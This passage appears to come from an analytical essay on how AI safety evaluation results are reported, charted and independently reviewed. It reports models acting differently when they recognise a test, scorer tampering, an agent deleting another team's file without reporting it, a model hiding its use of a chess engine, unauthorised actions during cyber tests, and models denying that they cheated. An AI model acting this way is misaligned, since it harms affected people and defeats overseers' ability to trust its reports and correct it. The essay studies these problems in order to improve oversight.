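*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *C* is 2.0, *D* is 1.5 and *α* is 2, the predicted score is 73 percent. Researchers can compare published scores with these predictions. If developers published only their good results, those results should tend to be higher than predicted.

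Researchers have to estimate a model's capability from its known scores. Suppose five tests, taken separately, would put a model's capability at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. All five together would give an estimate of about 2.0. If the developer published only the best three, the estimate would rise to about 2.1, and those scores would no longer look suspiciously high. Outsiders can help correct the estimate by running tests themselves, but only on the tests they choose to run.

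The data also has large gaps. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, about 19 percent of the possible combinations. Many of the tests are newer than many of the models, which probably explains most of the missing scores. But the researchers also dropped any model with three or fewer results, so a developer that published almost nothing about a model would not show up in the analysis.

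Specialization can also look like selective reporting. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the developers optimize for different things. A developer that published mainly coding results might be hiding a weakness in other areas, or it might just be reporting on the main use it sells its models for.

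Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose reporting was in question, paid for this study, and two of its five authors worked there. The study's code is public, so a reader who suspects that the funding influenced the results can rerun the analysis.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can rerun the GPQA benchmark more easily than they can rerun the evidence for a statement like "the risk from our models is low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* makes several such judgments. It notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, where models act against their developers' intentions and the consequences could be severe, from "very low" to "low". The report supports this rating with eight claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment,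 and Claude is the family of models being assessed.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

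A tracker could summarize all this as "Risk: low. Outside reviewer: agrees." Both statements would be accurate but would leave out the reason for the agreement, which affects what readers should expect next. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve unless something else changes, whereas a more capable model would be less of a worry if strong safeguards were keeping the risk low.

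The review was fairly lightweight. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording after feedback but none of its conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every number was right. This is the case's strongest evidence for the critics' view that the publisher matters.

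Anthropic has published many embarrassing details about its own work. Those that Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include training a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and leaving agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Companies have little reason to invent such mistakes, so readers can believe a company's admissions more readily than its claims of success. Readers still can't tell from these admissions how much the company left out.

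Outside scrutiny can also change a company's own figures. In July, Anthropic counted three break-ins by its models because its early scan had missed the transcripts of a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found those transcripts while assembling material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious. A chart drawn in July would have shown three incidents, which was correct as far as Anthropic knew until METR's request led staff to the fourth.

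### Terms for embedded evaluators

By the time METR published its review, it had begun working with Anthropic under different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine this material and publish their reasoning. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

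OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | The internal risk report | Internal tools and data, much as an employee could | Material within an agreed scope |
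| Can the company stop publication? | Yes | No | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Can the company redact? | Yes, any part | Yes, non-public information | Yes, confidential information |

Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer block an unwelcome report from the embedded team. This is an important change, but the first major result showed that a company can still keep a lot from readers without a veto.

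According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and interviewed its employees about fifteen times. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It measured a speed-up of 1.9 with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

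METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can learn little about why METR settled on two. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

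The October reviewers had seen one document and had nothing redacted, while the November team saw far more but could show readers a smaller share of what persuaded it. This trade-off will probably be common, because the evidence outsiders most need access to see is often what a company least wants its competitors to read. The deeper access still produced a disagreement that readers could see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

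*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks earlier, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she does not think they should have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If the evidence were published, other scientists could tell which evaluators are competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. The November assessment fell well short of this demanding standard, although METR was open about the shortfall. An official shown "about 2x, according to an independent assessor" has to trust METR's judgment, much as the reader of a release chart has to trust the developer's.

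### The interests of outside evaluators

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Updates* records that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator with that much funding can risk offending a developer. But it needs access, which only developers can give, and it may hesitate to publish something that could lead a developer not to invite it back.

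For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents they used internally. The companies had no right to approve the joint report, but each could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. This probably made it easier to persuade four rivals to take part. But it also means a company with bad results could drop out of such a comparison, and readers would see accurate results for the remaining companies without knowing that one had left.

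An organization that exists to study dangerous AI also has some interest in finding danger, because alarming results get more attention from donors and journalists. METR's verdicts on Anthropic don't closely match either incentive. In May, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported one of its conclusions about automated research, and in October and November it agreed that the risks were low while criticizing the evidence. This mixed record is mildly reassuring, but it can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened its relationship with Anthropic.

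The label "third-party" can also hide where the evidence came from. In September, METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests itself, with ten business days of access. It wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR explained all this in a note on independence and a description of its methods, but a tracker that showed only a tick under "independently evaluated" would omit these details.

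Government testers have interests too. In one cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's report. Both organizations had something to explain, because Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had designed the test.

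The two agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models might have been trained better, or they might have recognized that they were being evaluated. A bar chart of the incidents would look the same under either explanation, whichever organization published it.

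### Models that recognize a test

This possibility separates AI displays from most public statistics. A rain gauge, for example, does not change how much rain falls. People sometimes change their answers for a survey, though, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. That case was a scandal because engineers had written the software to cheat. A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a great deal of writing about how people test AI.

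An independent evaluator who runs the same test as the developer will get the same misleading score if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic also acknowledges in its August report that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

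AISI's testing suggests that this is getting harder to manage. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's bad behavior. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### What the 43 and 96 percent figures count

Two organizations published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 that appear to measure the same thing. Anthropic reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in 43 percent of audit transcripts. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

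Both figures could be correct, because the organizations used different scenarios and counted different events. AISI's scenarios may have looked more like tests. A count of voiced suspicion might also leave out a model that considers whether it is in an alignment evaluation and decides that it probably isn't. If someone drew the two figures as bars under the heading "evaluation awareness", AISI's bar would be 2.2 times as tall, and a reader who didn't know about these differences might conclude that Anthropic had played down the problem.

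Both figures measure awareness only indirectly. A model might recognize a test without writing about it, which would make a count of its written suspicions too low. It might also raise the possibility out of habit, which would make the count too high. To separate habit from recognition, researchers need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. A model that suspected a test in 96 percent of evaluations and 95 percent of real tasks could hardly tell the two apart. A model with rates of 43 percent and 1 percent would be much better at telling them apart, even though it suspected a test in fewer evaluations.

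For oversight, it matters more whether suspicion changes what the model does. A model might misbehave in 2 percent of tasks when it does not suspect a test and 0.2 percent when it does. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of evaluations, evaluators would measure a misbehavior rate of about 0.27 percent. If it suspected one in only 5 percent of real tasks, its rate in use would be about 1.9 percent, about seven times the measured rate. If suspicion did not change its behavior, it would misbehave equally often in both settings, however often it mentioned tests.

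Evaluators could look for this effect by comparing cases in which a model raised the possibility of a test with cases in which it did not. That comparison is very hard when the model raises it 96 percent of the time. Only 20 of 500 cases would then have no mention of a test, and a model that misbehaved in 2 percent of such cases would probably behave well in all 20. At 43 percent, evaluators would have 285 cases to examine and could expect five or six examples of misbehavior.

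## Whether disclosing the choices improves judgement

Anthropic disclosed the rule behind its 43 percent figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, but the figure is still easy to misread as the share of audit transcripts in which the model voiced a suspicion of being tested. The figure is based on the model's internal activity, according to the system card definition quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Forty-three percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, which means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

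cheema finds the system card's wording confusing and says that it offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior. A reader who learns the definition still can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or how far to lower their confidence in Anthropic's safety results.

Defenders of objectivity, critics of neutral displays and human factors engineers can all accept a display that discloses the choices made in designing it. But disclosure takes up space and readers' attention, so it is worthwhile only if it improves their judgments enough to justify both.

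### How an Evaluation Card works

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has built a public site that tries to disclose these choices for thousands of models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe the site as it stood in June 2026. They reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations about how to evaluate AI and report the results, and interviewed about a dozen people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. They didn't want to give developers another form to fill in, so software assembles each card from existing records: a community database of test results, automatically written descriptions of the tests, and public catalogs of models.

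Every score on a card has a path with up to five levels. For the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH", the path is:

1. Family: MATH, a group of related mathematics tests
2. Composite: the Artificial Analysis collection
3. Benchmark: MATH-500
4. Split: advanced math
5. Metric: accuracy

A reader who follows the path learns that 0.994 is the accuracy on one part of one test in the family. This matters because the three organizations that reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500 gave figures from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

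The software then computes four signals.

| Signal | Question it answers | How the software computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | It checks for the temperature (a setting for the randomness of answers) and the limit on answer length, plus three more items for agents |
| Completeness | How well documented is the test? | It averages 28 fields, such as the test's goals, scoring rules and known limitations |
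| Provenance | Who reported the score? | It labels the reporter as the developer, an outsider or a collaboration, and lists risks associated with the test |
| Comparability | Do the reported scores agree? | It flags a gap of more than 5 percent of the metric's range between setups or between reporters |

Readers can choose between two modes that use the same records. The research mode lists missing settings by name and might show that scores differ by 0.07 between setups with different temperatures. The summary mode, the default, is for regulators and other non-technical readers, and it describes a missing setting in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each test also has a short note on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

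Cards carry no letter grades, pass marks or completeness rankings, unlike the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades companies. Reuel and colleagues want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. They leave readers to decide whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. They worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents thorough paperwork as proof of a rigorous test. Leaving out grades only partly prevents this, because the completeness signal is still a number from 0 to 1 and anyone can sort by it.

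### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Their main findings were:

- 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one item needed to rerun the test, counting each combination of model, test and metric once.
- The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the documentation in the 28 fields.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model and benchmark pairs.
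- Where several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5 percent of the range in 51.9 percent of groups (94 of 181).

Taken at face value, these figures mean that readers can rarely check a score against a second source, and when they can, the sources disagree about half the time. That much disagreement is surprising, because when Epoch AI reran a science test on eight models, no score changed by more than 2.8 points. But Epoch was trying to reproduce the published results, while the audit collected whatever organizations had reported, often with different setups.

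The audit's methods probably account for some of the gaps. A setting counts as missing if it isn't in the database, even if a developer printed it in a PDF that the software didn't read. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6 percent for the outsiders' records. The zero rate could reflect how the database collects developers' results as well as how developers report them. Some reasoning models also don't let outside testers set a temperature, so there may be no temperature to record.

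The documentation figure depends heavily on the automatically written descriptions, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description averaged 93 percent completeness and those without averaged 11 percent. The median of 10.7 percent equals 3 fields out of 28, which is about what a benchmark gets without a description. A benchmark could receive that score even if its creators had documented it thoroughly in their own paper.

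The 51.9 percent figure depends on which pairs the researchers count. Of all the pairs that more than one party had reported, only 7.2 percent crossed the 5 percent threshold. That larger pool presumably includes many pairs for which the parties had no metric in common. Either percentage could appear on a slide as "the rate at which evaluators disagree".

Matching names is another source of error. The software has to recognize that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" are the same model, and do the same for benchmarks and metrics. In samples of 200 names of each type, it was right for 98.3 percent of models, 86.7 percent of metrics and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. If it treats two benchmarks as one, it can create a disagreement between organizations that never ran the same test, and if it splits one benchmark into two, it can hide that two organizations ran the same test.

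In one of the paper's examples, two organizations reported Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9 percent and 61.8 percent on the same test. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models.

The site is still useful, since GPT-5's conflicting scores on MATH-500 are hard to notice without it. But the audit is stronger evidence of incomplete public records than of careless evaluators.

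### The 5 percent line

The comparability signal uses the same threshold for every metric and ignores sampling variance, the variation between repeated measurements. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question on a test correctly, and two organizations test it with identical settings. If the test has 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers is 6.7 percentage points, enough to trigger the flag. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 60 percent of the time.

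If the test has 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points for each score and about 0.57 for the difference between them. A 4-point gap would be seven standard errors, far too large to be luck, but the card would show no flag. The line can therefore draw attention to noise on short tests and leave real differences unflagged on long ones.

It also works badly for rare events. If one organization reported that a model cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and another reported 4.1 percent, the second rate would be five times the first. The gap is only 3.3 percent of the metric's range, so the card wouldn't flag it.

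A threshold based on standard errors would solve much of this, but it requires knowing how many questions or runs are behind each score. Reuel and colleagues mention separate thresholds for different metrics as a possible extension. Anyone can propose a change to a signal in writing, and the project's steering group decides after a required 21 days of public comment. The 5 percent line is fairly arbitrary, but it has some procedural objectivity because both the line and the procedure for changing it are public.

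The schema has a similar weakness. All 28 fields count equally, so a missing link to a preregistered plan lowers the completeness score as much as a missing scoring rule. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of fields reflects a literature that focuses too much on English-language tests and the largest models, and that a widely used schema could entrench those choices.

### Evidence from readers

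The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the cards, and one called the time they saved "huge". But the researchers had recruited the interviewees through their own networks, and systematic usability tests are still to come. Nobody has shown that officials make better decisions with a card than without one. Experiments on other kinds of disclosure provide some indirect evidence.

Publishers may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments and 5,780 participants in total. People read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and one of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the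 number and its source fell only slightly. Verbal statements that a figure might be higher or lower caused most of this drop, while numerical ranges caused little or none.

That is encouraging for publishers, but the experiments measured trust, not whether people used the numbers well. Readers should trust a tracker's figures less if they are unreliable, so a disclosure that leaves that trust intact may not have worked.

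For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2020), Jessica Hullman surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 prominent designers. Most saw value in showing uncertainty, but leaving it out was the norm. Some didn't know how to calculate or explain it, and others worried about overwhelming readers or making the data look questionable. Hullman suggests that authors often use a chart to convey a message they have already checked, so uncertainty seems to get in the way. The trust experiments suggest that the worry about credibility is exaggerated, at least for numerical ranges. The worry about confusing readers is more reasonable, since people misread confidence intervals even when a caption explains them.

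Extra text seems to bother readers less than designers expect. In *Striking a Balance* (Stokes, Setlur and colleagues, 2022), 302 participants ranked the most heavily annotated line charts above sparser ones. The content of the text also influenced what they took away from the charts. A follow-up, *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst, 2023), found that text had little effect on how people predicted a trend but clearly affected how biased they thought the author was. This fits the experience of the designer who stopped adding arrows because readers distrusted them. An annotation that gives a definition or a count should therefore be safer than one that states a conclusion.

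Showing an alternative view may work better than describing one. *Visualization Guardrails* (Lisnic, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to expose cherry-picking in charts of data over time. Across three online experiments, adding some of the omitted data to the chart made people more skeptical of selective charts, though with limits. People in the water experiment also exaggerated a difference less when they saw both the full and the truncated axis. A visible break in the axis had no clear effect, and a general warning helped web agents only a little. A second view may help more because it gives readers something to compare, whereas a warning leaves them to work out how wrong the first view is.

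### Reporting advice from Anthropic and Batalis

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), its advice for people who design, run and report tests, Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A release chart could use the longer phrase as its heading, which would be much less impressive but much more informative.

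In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends that people interpreting results ask what the experiment actually measured and what claims that supports. Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a test showing that treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones. A researcher might conclude that the treatment suppresses production of the protein, but the cells could also be breaking it down faster.

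She applies the same reasoning to AI. Finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol doesn't show that a model can help a user with a failed experiment. A high score on a multiple-choice test may show only that the model can recognize the right answer in a list. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

The advice differs most over what counts as a measurement. Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did "the right thing" with a given input. In one of its examples, a user who means no harm asks about the appropriate dose of a drug, and a bad answer could cause harm. The test designer has to decide whether the right thing is to give the dose, give it with a warning, or refuse. Answering Batalis's first question would reveal that decision, because the result would have to be reported as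 something like "gave a correct dose with a warning in 90 percent of cases". A reader who thinks the model should have refused could then count that result as a failure.

Readers can ask Batalis's questions about any display, including one from a developer that has ignored Anthropic's advice. But readers can answer them only if the publisher supplies the details.

### Redrawing a panel on cheating

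Gray Swan's tracker has a panel short enough to redraw one step at a time. It covers 20 models, and five of the rates are 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0 for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9 for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The simplest version shows five bars under the heading "cheating rate". A reader can rank the models in a few seconds and would probably conclude that Fable 5.2 cheats five times as often as Astra.

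The first addition is an interval for each rate, which requires the number of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If every scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. The rates of 4.1, 50.9 and 62.8 percent are not, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

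The table assumes 250 independent runs per model and rounds the number of cheating runs to the nearest whole number. Its 95 percent intervals use the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula when a rate is close to zero.

| Model | Published rate | Cheating runs out of 250 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 | 0.2 to 2.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 10 | 2.2 to 7.2% |
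| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 20 | 5.2 to 12.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 127 | 44.6 to 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 157 | 56.7 to 68.6% |

The gap between the first three models and the last two is beyond doubt, but the one between Astra and Fable 5.2 is less certain. If those two had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 10 would still occur about 4 percent of the time.

Intervals take some effort to read, and the shortest ones would be hard to see on an axis that runs to 70 percent. A table or a separate chart for the low rates would be clearer but would take more room.

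These intervals are probably too narrow, because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. A model that cheated in all ten runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4.0 percent, as would a model that cheated in one of ten runs in each of ten scenarios. In the first case, the repeated runs add almost nothing to the first run of each scenario, so the evidence is closer to 1 scenario in 25 than to 10 runs in 250. The interval for 1 in 25 is 0.7 to 19.5 percent.

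Statisticians estimate this loss of information with a design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

*m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 10 runs per scenario and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 250 runs give only as much information as about 132 independent ones. The interval for a rate of 4 percent widens from 2.2–7.2 percent to about 1.8–8.9 percent.

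Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1 percent rate as Fable 5.2. According to Faisal, its published interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about a third wider than the interval in the table. Grouping or a total below 250 could explain the difference.

The wider interval suits a reader who wants to know how a model would behave in new scenarios of the same kind, and the narrower one suits a reader who cares only about these 25. A buyer whose work resembles one scenario would learn more from the rate for that scenario alone. Astra's 0.8 percent average could come from cheating 20 percent of the time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. Gray Swan's results for each environment would help such a buyer, but a reader would have to look through 11 sets of figures instead of one.

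As Faisal describes the test, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it. Many readers would call that reckless rather than cheating, and they might care more about it than about a manipulated score.

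Without a definition, readers may also compare rates that don't belong together. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it. The institute counted attempts to go beyond the task's scope or break its rules, such as searching the web for the answer. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives a rate of 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, almost the same as Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0 percent from Gray Swan. The two bars would be nearly equal but represent different behavior on different tasks.

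The same article gives GPT-5.4's result as 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent. Printing the count adds only a few characters and lets a reader calculate an interval of roughly 11.3 to 17.5 percent if the runs were independent.

How clearly the task forbids a shortcut also matters. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra played chess against a strong program in a test of "your ability". It used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out with its own reasoning, and Astra did not use the engine in the next five games. Five games are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the change is far too large to be luck. Whether the first 20 games count as cheating depends on whether an available tool is part of the model's ability, but hiding its use is a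 problem either way.

A one-sentence definition takes little time to read, but a list of every rule in all 25 scenarios would take much longer. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

An interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes about which runs were dishonest. People and AI judges usually decide this, and both can be unreliable, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. A model that never cheated would score 1.0 percent, more than Astra's published rate. A model that cheated 62 percent of the time would score about 56 percent, which would barely change anyone's opinion of it. Small judging errors therefore matter most for the models at the top of the ranking.

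Efroni avoids much of this problem by building detectable shortcuts into coding tasks, so that software can identify when an agent takes one. This method can catch only the shortcuts someone built in. If a panel relies on judges, a note of how often they agreed with careful human review would be useful to a specialist, but most buyers wouldn't know how to use it.

**The tester and the date.** Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A short line could state both facts, but readers may not know how much to adjust for them. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they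 exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Gray Swan's situation is quite different, since nothing suggests that it gains from a particular ranking. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that disclosing an interest cancels its effect.

Including the date takes almost no effort. Gray Swan dates its reports on Astra and Gemini 4 Neon to November 17 and 18, 2026, and it was still changing the tracker on December 2. A buyer who finds a dated screenshot in March can see that newer models, or a newer version of the test, may have replaced these results.

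**The decision served.** The tracker is meant to help businesses judge the risk of deploying particular models and developers agree on common standards, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Those are broad purposes, and a panel could name a narrower one. A caption for buyers might read:

> This is the average share of test runs, across 25 private scenarios, in which an agent tampered with the scorer, undermined the task's goal or crossed a boundary, shown with 95 percent intervals. Gray Swan ran and paid for the tests, and also sells evaluations to AI developers. The results are as of December 2, 2026. They are meant for comparing models for supervised work, not for deciding that a model needs no supervision.

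The caption has about 65 words, compared with 12 in the tracker's description of the metric. At 240 words a minute, it takes roughly 16 seconds to read instead of 3. That is a short time for someone choosing a model for a year, but far too long for an operator if the caption appears with every alert. Operators could learn the definition in training, and the screen could show only the count and the date.

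Naming a decision also makes the panel less useful to everyone else. A researcher who studies why agents cheat would want the results for each scenario, and an official might want the rate for the worst one. Even to a buyer, some additions matter more than others. Someone choosing between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash should read the definition but can ignore the intervals, because no plausible interval would reverse the order. Someone choosing between Astra and Fable 5.2 needs both, and may find price or speed a better reason to prefer one.
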